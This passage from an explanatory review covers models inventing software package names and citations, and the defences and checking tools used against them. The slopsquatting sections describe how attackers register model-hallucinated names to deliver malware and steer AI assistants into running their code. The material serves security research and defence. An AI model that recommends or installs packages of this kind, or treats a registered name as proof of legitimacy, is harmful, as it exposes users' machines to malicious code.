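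Mislabeled names also affect tests of questioning. If a real module is on the list of invented packages, a model that correctly says it exists is marked wrong. The wording of the 2024 test, "a valid Python package", makes this worse, since many programmers use "package" loosely for anything they can import.

### Asking the model to revise its answer

If a model can recognize its own inventions, it might also remove them. Spracklen and colleagues tried this by asking two models whether each package they had named was valid. If a model answered no, it had to write a new answer without that package, up to five times. The researchers compared this with retrieval, which adds five short statements about relevant real packages to the request before the model answers.

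| Defence | DeepSeek 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Revision | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Further training on valid answers | 2.7% | 10.3% |

CodeLlama gained almost nothing from revision, as expected of a model that calls most packages valid. Further training worked best, but afterwards DeepSeek passed 25% of a set of programming tests, down from 51%.

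Revision lowered DeepSeek's false discovery rate only from 16% to 13%, which is more puzzling because the model had judged about four in five of its own names correctly. If it caught 78% of its inventions and wrongly rejected 22% of its real packages, deleting every name it rejected would have lowered the rate to about 5%, but would also have removed those real packages.

The difference is probably that revision makes the model write a replacement, which can also be invented. This happened in *Brooks*, where Claude replaced false quotations with new ones. A programmer who gets a "no" from a model should probably not ask the same model for a substitute, or at least should check the substitute as carefully as the original.

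The 2026 comparison by Djire and colleagues tested the same two defences more widely. Here are the averages for the eight models in each language:

| Language | No defence | Revision | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| JavaScript | 23% | 18% | 36% |
| Ruby | 35% | 32% | 12% |
| Rust | 38% | 33% | 13% |
| All four | 29.7% | 25.6% | 18.1% |

Retrieval gave the lowest rate of invented packages of any defence in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but it raised the rate in JavaScript for seven of the eight models, from 34% to 61% for one small Gemma model. The researchers suspect that the npm index, or the way the software searched it, caused the increase. Unlike a lookup, retrieval doesn't check the finished answer, so the model can still name a package that doesn't exist.

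Revision did no better on average than setting the temperature to 0, which also gave 25.6% and needs no extra questions. The effect of revision varied widely between models. It was the best defence for Llama 3.1 8B in all four languages, and that model's Python rate fell from 24.5% to 10.8%. Revision increased the rate in 12 of the 32 combinations. DeepSeek 6.7B's Python rate more than doubled, from 12.6% to 26.4%, although a model of the same family and size had improved slightly in the 2024 study.

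Revision also shortened the lists. Across repeated runs in Python, the models named 79,965 packages with no defence, 59,910 with retrieval and 39,465 with revision. When the models wrote whole programs instead of lists, revision produced more packages, both real and invented. All eight models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so these results don't show how well a large current model would revise its answers.

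In the Rust study, revision worked slightly better than retrieval. Revision lowered the rate by 2 to 3 percentage points for all three models, while retrieval lowered it by 1 to 2 points for two models and raised it slightly for the third. Djire and colleagues measured a much larger drop from retrieval in Rust, of 25 points. The kinds of error may explain the difference. A list of relevant crates can help a model that would otherwise invent a crate, but it can't correct a missing import line, and no defence can correct errors made by the software that reads the code. Zheng and colleagues also told the revising models to write out the full names of standard modules, which targets the most common error in their data.

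In the hardest test, Djire and colleagues told the models to install and use packages that didn't exist, as a user might after copying a name from an earlier answer. On average, 73% of the packages the models then named were invented. Revision and retrieval each lowered this share to only about 60%.

Models again differed widely in how well they recovered. In Python, revision lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 71% to 33%, but the smallest DeepSeek model stayed at about 80%. This resembles how models described imaginary dissents when a question assumed they existed. Someone who suspects that a package is invented should therefore ask in an independent session whether it exists, before requesting code that uses it.

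## Attackers who register invented package names

Slopsquatters register invented package names, upload malicious code under them and wait for a model to recommend the packages. Almost anyone can do this because, as Churilov points out, neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's first upload.

Slopsquatting resembles two older attacks, but relies on a different mistake:

| Attack | Name the attacker registers | Mistake it relies on |
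|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | One very close to a popular package's name | A person mistypes the name |
| Dependency confusion | The name of a company's private package | The company's installer fetches the public package instead |
| Slopsquatting | One that models tend to invent | A model recommends a package that nobody had made |

Dependency confusion became widely known after incidents at companies such as Uber and Apple in 2020 and 2021, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*. These categories of attack can overlap. Many of the invented names that Churilov's models share are almost identical to a real package's name, so an attacker who registered one might also catch people who mistype the real name.

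Gooding (2025) credits the word "slopsquatting" to Seth Larson, a developer at the Python Software Foundation, and its spread to a post by Andrew Nesbitt, who runs the package-tracking site Ecosyste.ms. Nesbitt called it "the AI brother of typosquatting", in a definition that Willison (2025) reproduced. The security researcher Bar Lanyado had described the attack in 2023, before it had this name.

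### Lanyado's empty package

Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending the command `pip install huggingface-cli`. The AI company Hugging Face makes a tool with that name, but it comes inside a package called `huggingface_hub`. In December 2023, Lanyado registered an empty package named `huggingface-cli` on PyPI.

In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado reported "more than 30k authentic downloads" in three months. Some software downloads every new package to scan it, so he also uploaded a package with a nonsense name to see how many downloads came from scanners. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure for about the same period, more than 15,000, and neither account explains the difference.

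Either figure shows that an attacker who registered this name could have reached many computers, but the number of people who installed the package is unknown because an automated build may download it again every time it runs. The nonsense package is also an imperfect control, since software that follows links or instructions in real projects wouldn't download it.

The downloads also don't show how often a model suggested the name. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* notes that they could have come from generated code, bad advice on forums or users' own mistakes. A person could easily guess the name, because the real tool is called the same thing. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) reports that by February 2024, Alibaba's installation instructions for a research project included the wrong command. Anyone who followed those instructions would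 have downloaded Lanyado's package without asking a model.

### Sorting the incidents

To confirm that an attack was slopsquatting, someone has to show both that the package was malicious and that a model had produced its name before the attacker registered it. Most of the public cases meet only one of these conditions:

| Case | Was the package malicious? | Evidence that a model invented the name first |
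|---|---|---|
| Lanyado's package, 2023 | No | Strong, since he registered it after seeing models recommend it |
| `react-codeshift`, January 2026 | No | Strong, since the name comes from a batch of generated files |
| PhantomRaven, 2025 | Yes | Weak, since it rests on a judgement about the names |
| npm campaign, August 2026 | Yes | Weak, for the same reason |
| One npm package in Churilov's data, 2026 | Yes, according to a malware record | Strong, since a model produced the name before anyone registered it |

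Lanyado's package was a demonstration by a researcher. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reported a newer demonstration from July 2026, in which researchers used names that popular AI assistants hallucinate to run their own code through those assistants. Such demonstrations are good evidence that the attack can work, but they don't show that criminals have used it.

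Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the invented package name `react-codeshift` on January 14, 2026, so that no attacker could. His article *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* reports that 237 GitHub repositories already mentioned it. Many of the mentions were in skill files, which give coding agents instructions for particular tasks. Aikido traced the name to a single upload of 47 generated skill files and suggests that a model blended the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

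In this case, a model needed to invent the name only once, because people then copied the files. Some agents tried to install the package, but it got only about two downloads a day. At that rate, it would take 41 years to reach the 30,000 downloads that Lanyado reported, so the number of repositories that mention a name is a poor guide to how many computers an attacker would reach.

In October 2025, the security company Koi Security discovered PhantomRaven, an attack in which someone had been uploading npm packages that stole developers' passwords and access keys. The company linked the accounts that uploaded them to one operator, partly because their email addresses were numbered in sequence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reported 126 packages with 86,434 downloads. At least 80 were still available when Koi Security published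 its findings.

The link to invented names is less certain. According to The Hacker News (2025), Koi Security concluded that the operator had chosen names that models hallucinate. But a person, or a program that combines common technical words, could also produce plausible names. Finding the same names in language models' answers from before the campaign would be much better evidence.

In a larger campaign in August 2026, attackers published almost 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports that the packages infected Windows, macOS and Linux computers as soon as a program loaded them. These names were also plausible in the way a model's inventions are, but that doesn't establish where the attackers got them.

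The npm package in Churilov's data comes closest to a confirmed case. One of his models produced the name in April 2026, when no such package existed. Someone then registered it, and npm removed the package as malicious. The attacker might still have thought of the name independently.

A malware record doesn't always mean that a criminal published the package, either. OpenSourceMalware reports that researchers seeking bug bounties, which companies pay for finding security flaws, accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV, a public database of software security problems, between October 2024 and January 2025.

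### Six months with a public list

Churilov found that package while investigating whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. He hadn't planned to publish any list. On April 29, 2026, he privately sent the names that all five models had invented to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. The next day, he put the list in his public code repository by mistake.

He noticed in July, but the list remained in the repository's history and in an open archive until November 7, and someone else's public copy still contains it. Most of the other names in his data had never been public, which gave him a natural experiment. If publication attracts squatters, they should have registered more of the published names than of the unpublished ones.

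Before checking the registries, Churilov wrote down how he would compare the groups. Names that all five models invent may be more attractive to squatters than rarer ones, so he mainly compared them with names that exactly four models had invented. He also matched the names for length and frequency.

| Comparison | Published names registered | Unpublished names registered |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, similar names only | 0 of 87 | 2 of 101 (2.0%) |
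| All names | 1 of 104 (1.0%) | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) |

People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in about six months. Publishing the names had no visible effect, but the experiment was too small to detect a small one. If publication had doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, there would still have been a 17% chance of no registrations among the 87 published names (0.98⁸⁷). Churilov calculates that he could have reliably detected only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

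The results make a rush of registrations unlikely. In the main comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication runs from a fall of 6.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5.

That finding applies to a list whose archive had only 20 downloads, and nobody knows whether any attacker read it. A widely shared list might have a larger effect. But attackers could also make their own list, since Churilov estimates that collecting his data cost about $1,160 in model fees.

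Registry rules could also have hidden an effect, because nobody could register some of the published names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that only 41 of the more than 100 Python names he had sent were open to registration. PyPI and Socket may also have watched the published names more closely, because he had warned them about those names but not the others.

The 25 registrations weren't all attacks. One package carried malware, one was an empty placeholder that its publisher described as a reservation, and the only package whose name was published was also empty. Churilov didn't inspect the files in the other 22, so the number of malicious packages could be anywhere from 1 to 23.

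Before the experiment began, attackers had also published malware under at least 23 of the names that the models recommended, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries removed those packages, and npm now holds its 13 names itself, so attackers can't simply take them again. But the models still recommended the removed packages, which shows that removing a malicious package doesn't remove its name from what models have learned.

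### Existence and legitimacy

Once someone registers an invented name, a lookup finds a package. The check that exposed the invention the day before now passes it.

A package whose name matches one that a model supposedly invented is not necessarily an attack. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that researchers had given as examples of invented names, and all four existed on PyPI. A model had suggested one of them for extracting tables from PDF files, but the package of that name formats plain-text tables and was last updated in November 2012. Installing it would waste a programmer's time, but there is no reason to think that its author registered the name to exploit a model's mistake.

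Checking that a package exists removes most invented names if outsiders have registered few of them, so Schipper goes too far in the subtitle by claiming that the check "is not a defence". Suppose a model names 1,000 packages and 50 are invented, which is close to the rates Churilov measured. If outsiders have registered 1% of the invented names, the check leaves about 0.5 invented names on average, and the false discovery rate falls from 5% to about 0.05%.

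This calculation underestimates the remaining risk because attackers can choose the names that models repeat most. It also leaves out packages that already existed but weren't what the user needed, like the table formatter.

Asking a model might help here, because registering a package doesn't change what an existing model has learned. If a package exists but several older models don't recognize its name, the user has reason to inspect it. None of the studies covered here tests combining a registry lookup with questions to models, and the models would also fail to recognize many new or obscure packages. The check would also become less useful as later models learn the squatted name from files that mention it.

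Attackers can mislead a model more directly if it has web search. In January 2025, Google's AI-written search summaries recommended a malicious npm package that imitated a real one, according to a Register report in the AI Incident Database. The Register warned that such summaries may just repeat a package's own description, which an attacker can write.

### Did half of the inventions already exist?

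*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports that half of the packages its detector flagged as hallucinations were already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu gave 300 Python requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. About a third of the requests were adversarial, such as those naming a package that didn't exist.

The detector has two layers. The first looks up each name and rejects it if PyPI has no such package. If the package exists, the second layer flags it if it looks suspicious, based on eight features of the name and two of the PyPI record (the number of maintainers and whether it links to GitHub). Across 385 runs, including some by a larger Llama model, the detector flagged 179 of 823 package mentions. Of these, 90 were of packages that existed, so a lookup alone would have missed them.

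Many of those 90 mentions were probably correct code. The software reads names from import lines as well as install commands, and six of the flagged names, which account for 54 of the 90 flags, are modules of well-known packages such as the image libraries Pillow and scikit-image. PyPI lists separate packages under the same six names, and the detector evaluated those instead. Churilov had to correct the same kind of confusion in his own data.

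Without those 54, 36 of the remaining 125 flagged mentions (29%) involved a package that existed. That share could be too low, since a few of the 54 may have been real mistakes in install commands, or too high, because Raj and Sahu didn't check whether the other packages were poor imitations or legitimate niche projects.

A security rule helped cause the false alarms. The detector translates a module name into a package name only when PyPI has no package under the module's name. If it always translated, an attacker who registered a module's name could benefit from the real package's good record. Treating import lines and install commands separately would keep this protection and reduce false alarms, since an import line doesn't download anything.

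Raj and Sahu's figures also differ from Churilov's because the two studies measure different things. Churilov's 1% is the share of invented names that someone later registered, while Raj and Sahu's 50% is the share of flagged packages that already existed. Neither figure is the share of recommendations that lead to malware.

When the small model kept producing flagged names, the system passed the request to Llama 3.3 70B, which gave an answer without flagged names in only 14 of 85 cases. The two models often invented the same names. Raj and Sahu suggest using a second model from another family, but they didn't test one.

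### When the registry is the answer key

Attackers can poison a package registry by registering names that models invent. Any method that treats every registered name as valid can then give wrong results. For example, Churilov describes a method that checks the registry to label a model's package names as real or invented, then trains the model to stop producing the invented ones. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the method labels it as real, so training doesn't discourage the model from recommending it.

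The same thing can happen without any training. A coding tool might ask a model to revise its answer until every package in it exists. Suppose the model's first two suggestions are unregistered inventions and the third is a squatted name. The tool rejects the two harmless suggestions and accepts the dangerous one. Retrieval has a similar weakness if its index contains malicious packages, because it can present them to the model as recommended options.

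Registrations of invented names can also distort measurements of how often models invent packages. If researchers look up a model's answers a year later, they will count as real every invented name that someone has since registered. The measured rate of invention would then fall as squatters became more active.

Dates help with this, so Churilov checked whether each package was newer than the model's answer. A developer could also check names against a copy of the registry from before the model's release, but that copy would lack legitimate packages published since.

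At the rate Churilov found, poisoning would change only about 1% of the labels for invented names in six months. That would add little noise to training if the names were random, but attackers could choose the names that a particular tool recommends most often.

### Restricting what a model can recommend

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prevents a model from writing invented package names in install commands. The software takes a list of permitted packages and detects when the model starts a `pip install` command. If the model has written `pip install beautifuls`, the software blocks every next token that can't lead to a permitted name, such as `beautifulsoup4`. It lets the name end only when it matches one on the list. It doesn't interfere with text outside install commands.

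In tests on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this reduced invented packages to zero. It added less than 0.6 seconds to the average answer. The models' scores on a programming test didn't change, as expected, because the software acts only on install commands.

A model that never invents package names can still recommend malicious packages. The list in the experiment was PyPI's index of more than 700,000 packages, so it would permit a name an attacker had registered. The restriction could even cause a harmful installation. If a model starts to write a name that doesn't exist, the software steers it to one that does, which may be unrelated or malicious, whereas without the restriction the install command would have failed.

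The method makes more sense with a shorter list of packages that a company has already reviewed, an option the researchers mention. A malicious package could then get in only if the reviewers had missed it. The list would need regular updates, and programmers would have to wait for approval before using anything new. The software so far covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers, but agents often add packages in other ways, such as editing a project's list of requirements.

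### Judging a package by its history

Where a reviewed list isn't practical, a tool can look for signs that a registered package is unusual. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) describe a registry check as "structurally blind" to names that attackers have registered. So they also consider a package's age, its number of releases, and whether it names an author and has a proper summary.

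In 1,734 code samples from six models, these signals raised ten flags that a lookup had missed. All ten came from two packages, and the researchers didn't judge either to be malicious. They gave each only about a 30% chance of being a problem, which justifies a closer look but not blocking it. They report a statistically significant improvement over a lookup, but their test treats repeated flags on the same package as separate evidence.

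Age is probably harder to fake than a description or a link to GitHub, because an attacker has to wait. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) includes an anecdote about an engineer at the software company Softjourn who almost installed a malicious package that a coding agent had recommended. The company required a manual check, and the engineer stopped after seeing that the source repository was only a few days old and had almost no downloads. Nobody has independently confirmed the story. Checks like this also penalize new legitimate packages, which look the same in their first weeks.

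A high download count is weaker evidence that a package is safe than a low count is that it is dangerous. Lanyado's package would have looked popular after three months even though it was empty. OpenSourceMalware describes a suspected slopsquatting package on npm that had 168,000 downloads and remained available after someone reported it.

Registries can block names before anyone misuses them. npm refuses new names that are too similar to existing ones, according to Root.cz, and PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names. Some registries reserve groups of names for their owners, as .NET's does with prefixes such as "Microsoft". Partly for this reason, only 21% of the .NET prompts that produced an invented package in Lanyado's tests of GPT-4 and other models gave a name that an attacker could have used. Socket and PyPI still found 53 usable Python and JavaScript names on Churilov's original list.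 Blocking every plausible invention would also prevent people from using those names for real packages.

### Approving what an agent installs

A coding agent can recommend a package and install it in the same session, so many tools ask the user for permission first. That helps only if the user can tell a good package from a bad one. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes running a command from the documentation for MikroORM, a real database library. The command failed because nobody had registered the package it named. If an attacker had registered it, Eriksen would have seen only the package's name, its version and a request to proceed. "I would've just hit y. Everyone does," he wrote.

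A better prompt would show when the package first appeared, who published it and whether the project already uses it. Users would also be less likely to approve everything out of habit if the prompt appeared only for packages new to the project. These are reasonable inferences from Eriksen's example, but he didn't test them.

Approval should also apply to a particular version. In January 2026, an attacker published three versions of a fake Python spellchecker that contained malicious code but never ran it, according to The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026). The next version ran the code as soon as a program loaded the spellchecker. Someone who had tested an early version and found nothing wrong could have installed the working malware as a routine update.

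## Invented references in published research, and the tools that look them up

In January 2026, GPTZero reported that it had scanned the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It found 100 invented citations in 53 of them (1.1%). Three to five referees had reviewed each of these papers, according to *Hallucination Detector*.

GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and invented citations, so it benefits when people hear that referees miss them. Its software flagged the citations, and its staff then checked each one by hand. Mohammad Samar Ansari sorted the same 100 citations by hand, as mentioned in the first section, and found something wrong with every one, which supports GPTZero's list. He didn't examine the citations that GPTZero had passed, so his work doesn't measure how many invented citations the scan missed.

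In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found about 300 papers with invented references across three language technology conference series. Half of those papers were from one conference, EMNLP 2025.

### Two larger audits

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 146,932 invented references entered four large collections in 2025. Three of them, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold preprints, which authors post before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, is an archive of biomedical journal articles. The data ended in August, so the annual figure assumes that the trend continued.

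The researchers searched an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the titles of 111 million references, and found 95.1% of them. They then removed references to non-academic sources and corrected titles that their software had misread, which left 1.54% without a match. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

Some real works still had no match, because of formatting errors or because no index listed them. This was also true before ChatGPT, and the unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers treat that earlier share as the ordinary error rate and count only the excess as invented. For example, if the unmatched share rose from 10 per 1,000 references in 2022 to 14 per 1,000 in 2025 (made-up numbers), four of the 14 would count as invented, but the comparison wouldn't show which four.

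| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate would be too high if ordinary errors had also become more common since 2022. But papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references, which makes language models the more likely cause. The estimate could also be too low, because the researchers accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, and several papers can cite the same invented title.

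Topaz and colleagues judged biomedical references one by one in an audit published in The Lancet in 2026. Badalova and Mayr (2026) summarize the method in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. The audit covered about 97 million references with a PubMed number or a DOI, a permanent code that leads to a publication's record. A reference counted as fabricated only if its number or DOI led to a different work and its title was missing from the major databases. This rule excludes most typing errors, since a title search still finds a real paper whose DOI was mistyped. It also excludes unindexed works whose number or DOI leads to the right record. Software and people then checked for remaining false alarms.

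The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. (The Lancet has since published an erratum, so anyone quoting these figures should check it first.)

Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone as the Lancet audit found there in 38 months. Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. The Lancet audit left out 28 million references that had no code, and an invented paper is especially likely to lack one. The audit also needed evidence against each reference it counted, which Zhao and colleagues didn't need to estimate the excess.

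Both audits show that editors and moderators miss many invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv passed its moderation. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, where 85.3% of the invented references remained.

Most of the growth in invented references came from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references had no match, so a referee who checks three or four references will usually miss the invented ones. When an invented reference named real people as authors, those people had published 68.8% more papers than authors named in comparable real references. This fits the earlier examples of models attributing invented titles to famous people.

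### How a lookup tool decides

Most citation checkers work in four steps:

1. They split the reference into title, authors, journal or conference, and year.
2. They search one or more indexes for the closest records.
3. They compare each field with those records and combine the results into a score.
4. They pass or flag the reference, depending on a threshold.

The checker that *Hallucination Detector* evaluates uses a language model for the first step and searches only Semantic Scholar. It gives the title, authors and journal a similarity score from 0 to 100 each and combines them:

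score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

The software labels a reference "verified" if it scores 80 or more, "partial" if it scores from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" if it scores lower. The year doesn't count toward the score. If the software can't read the authors or journal, it uses the title's score in their place.

Take *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, the book that GPT-4 invented and attributed to Hillier and Lieberman. The closest record would probably be their real book, *Introduction to Operations Research*. One common measure of similarity doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the two titles. If the checker used it, the title would score 2 × 35/(55 + 35), or 78. Both authors match, so they score 100. A book has no journal, so the title's 78 replaces that score too:

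0.60 × 78 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.15 × 78 = 83.5

The lookup labels the invented book "verified". With two unrelated authors, the book would score 58.5 and count as "likely hallucinated". It therefore passes a lenient lookup because of its listed authors, which is also why it passed the author question. Requiring an exact title would catch it but would also flag real references with shortened titles, as Naser's strict threshold could.

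When the researchers gave this checker GPTZero's 100 NeurIPS citations, it labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". All six verified citations had titles that nearly or exactly matched a real paper's. One got a perfect score because the software had read neither its authors nor its journal, so only the title counted. Author names were the best indicator overall, scoring 8 on average against 62 for titles, although the formula gives titles more than twice as much weight.

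### False alarms about real references

That test contained no real references, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 by hand and found problems with the other 33, such as wrong authors, wrong DOIs or works they couldn't trace.

| Tool | Problem references caught | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
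| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 (28%) |

Even the tool with the fewest false alarms flagged more than a quarter of the real references. Many of these errors occurred because the software misread a reference in a PDF before searching for it. Others occurred because an index lacked the work or limited the number of searches. The sample is small, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 problem references, so the ranking of the tools could easily change with other documents.

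GPTZero also flags many real references. In Shi and colleagues' collection from real manuscripts, it missed 28% of the fakes and flagged 1,358 of the 2,889 real citations (47%). The researchers labelled a citation as real only if its main details matched the record, so these weren't borderline cases.

Shi and colleagues' own checker did much better on the same citations, catching 95% of the fakes and flagging 5% of the real ones. It searches the web first and tries Google Scholar and publishers' pages only if that fails. But the researchers designed both the checker and the test, so the checker may do worse on other tests.

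### A direct comparison of lookup and questioning

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested lookups and direct queries on the same references. They took real machine-learning papers, mostly from 2021 to 2023, and added faulty references of 14 kinds, from entirely invented papers to real papers with the wrong conference. They asked 12 models to judge each reference from memory. They also tested models that could search, a simple check of whether the DOI works, and bibtex-updater, a lookup program that Reizinger wrote.

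The table applies their results to 1,000 references of which 20 are faulty, the rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

| Method | Faulty references caught (of 20) | Real references flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI check only | 4 | 42 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 18 | 151 | 11% |
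| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, from memory | 18 | 688 | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 with searches | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| bibtex-updater | 16 | 50 | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 with searches | 20 | 36 | 35% |

The lookup program's flags were correct more often than those of any model that worked from memory. But Kim and colleagues leave it out of their ranking because Reizinger developed it alongside the test. The two Claude models caught more faulty references than the program did but raised three times as many false alarms.

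Most flags are wrong even for the best methods because real references are far more common than faulty ones. If 0.39% of references were faulty, the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, about one in 46 of Sonnet 4.6's flags would be right. The comparison is slightly unfair because their estimate counts only nonexistent titles, whereas a wrong conference also counts as a fault here.

The models' results depend heavily on details that a user may not notice. In a smaller test, rewording the prompt changed the same model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Opus 4.7's rate also rose from 7% in May to 15% in September, apparently because the service running the model had changed. The rates differed even more between CiteAudit's two tests. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real citations in Shi and colleagues' generated test but 48% of those from manuscripts, while Claude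 Sonnet 4.5 flagged 94% in the generated test and 26% from manuscripts. Shi and colleagues consider the two tests highly consistent, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Models detected invented papers more reliably than wrong details. The median model caught 52% of references that gave a real title with another paper's authors, 67% of those that changed a word or two of a real title, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need", and at least 81% of every other main kind of fault. A DOI check misses an altered title if the DOI is right, but a program that compares titles can catch it. Indexes are less useful when someone cites a preprint as a conference paper, because they often don't record the difference.

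### Why searching made some models worse

Giving GPT-5.1 up to five searches per reference raised the share of faults it caught from 84% to 97%, but it still flagged almost half of the real references. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate more than tripled when it could consult bibtex-updater. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

Every index lacks some real papers. If three indexes each lack 20% of them and the gaps are independent, at least one index will lack a given real paper 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), but all three will lack it less than 1% of the time (0.2³). Kim and colleagues compared two rules for flagging references, using the same search results. They wrongly flagged 73% of real references when they flagged any reference missing from at least one index, and 5% when they flagged only those missing from all of them.

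A lookup tool should therefore report "not found in this index" separately from "the record contradicts this reference". Finding a different paper at the cited DOI is much stronger evidence against a reference than an empty search. The same applies to the invented *Varghese* case, whose cited page number led to a different case.

### Recent and obscure works

Direct queries should work badly on papers too new to be in a model's training data, and Kim and colleagues confirmed this with 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%, and eight of the 12 models flagged 60% to 89% of the papers as invented.

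The two Claude models, which had more recent training data than most of the others, flagged only 7% and 12%. They may have been less likely to flag unfamiliar titles, or these papers may have been in their training data. Telling models when their training ended also reduced false alarms, but mainly because they then gave no verdict on more references.

Indexes can also be missing recent papers, but only until someone adds them, whereas a model's training data stays the same. Kim and colleagues found that no method was reliable for papers from the past year without that reminder.

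Their test shows less about obscure work, because most of its real references come from five of the largest machine-learning conferences. The researchers also had language models make up 113 references for the test and used databases to remove any that happened to exist. A later check found that 23 of the remaining references were real papers, so even a careful search can miss real work. Outside machine learning, bibtex-updater still had a low false-alarm rate but left more references undecided.

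Invented references can also enter the indexes. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. A tool that accepts such an entry would pass the invented reference, much as a registry check passes an invented package name once someone has registered it. Tools can reduce this risk by requiring a DOI record, a publisher's page or the text itself.

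### Whether questioning adds anything to a lookup

Many lookup tools use language models, but mostly to read references or compare them with search results. A different use is to question the model about what it learned in training, and there is little evidence that this helps.

In one of Kim and colleagues' set-ups, GPT-5.1 received each reference along with bibtex-updater's result and gave the final verdict. It caught 84% of the faults but wrongly flagged 14% of the real references, compared with 82% and 5% for bibtex-updater alone.

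Sending a model only the undecided references worked much better. The published rates imply that bibtex-updater left about 155 of 1,119 references undecided, roughly 105 of them faulty and 50 real. Flagging all of these would catch 99% of the faults but also flag about 15% of the real references. With Sonnet 4.6 examining them, the false-alarm rate was about 4%. (That is lower than the program's own 5%, although a second stage can only add flags, so the two figures presumably come from different runs.)

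However, Sonnet 4.6 could make up to five searches for each undecided reference. The improvement may have come entirely from these searches, so it isn't evidence that questioning a model's memory helps.

No published test appears to compare a lookup with the author question, resampling or cross-examination on the same references. Kim and colleagues asked models to name a paper's authors from its title, but only to check whether the models had memorized the test. Repeating this question in independent sessions for each undecided reference would be a simple way to make the comparison.

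Questioning a model could help most with works that were in its training data but that no index covers, such as technical reports, manuals and old web pages. An ordinary web search would probably miss few of these. A regional journal too obscure for any index is likely to be rare in the training data too. None of the tools covered here has a published test on this kind of material.

Lookups are also cheaper and faster. Kim and colleagues put the cost of bibtex-updater at a fraction of a cent per reference, 100 to 1,000 times less than asking a model. In Shi and colleagues' test, their checker took 11 seconds for ten references and GPT-5.2 took 49. Repeating a question or cross-examining the model would multiply its cost. In practice, the main burden is the time people spend on false alarms, so a method that raises fewer of them has an advantage.

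### Penalties for authors

False alarms matter more now that authors can lose a publication over an invented reference. If a checker has a 5% chance of flagging each real reference, independently of the others, a paper with 40 real references has an 87% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.95⁴⁰).

ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, treats hallucinated references as a breach of its code of ethics. For 2026, it ran an automated checker that searched bibliographic databases and the web. ICLR's retrospective admits that the checker had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references to foreign papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. So at least three people reviewed every paper with a flagged reference. ICLR rejected all papers confirmed to contain invented references without further review, but let authors appeal.

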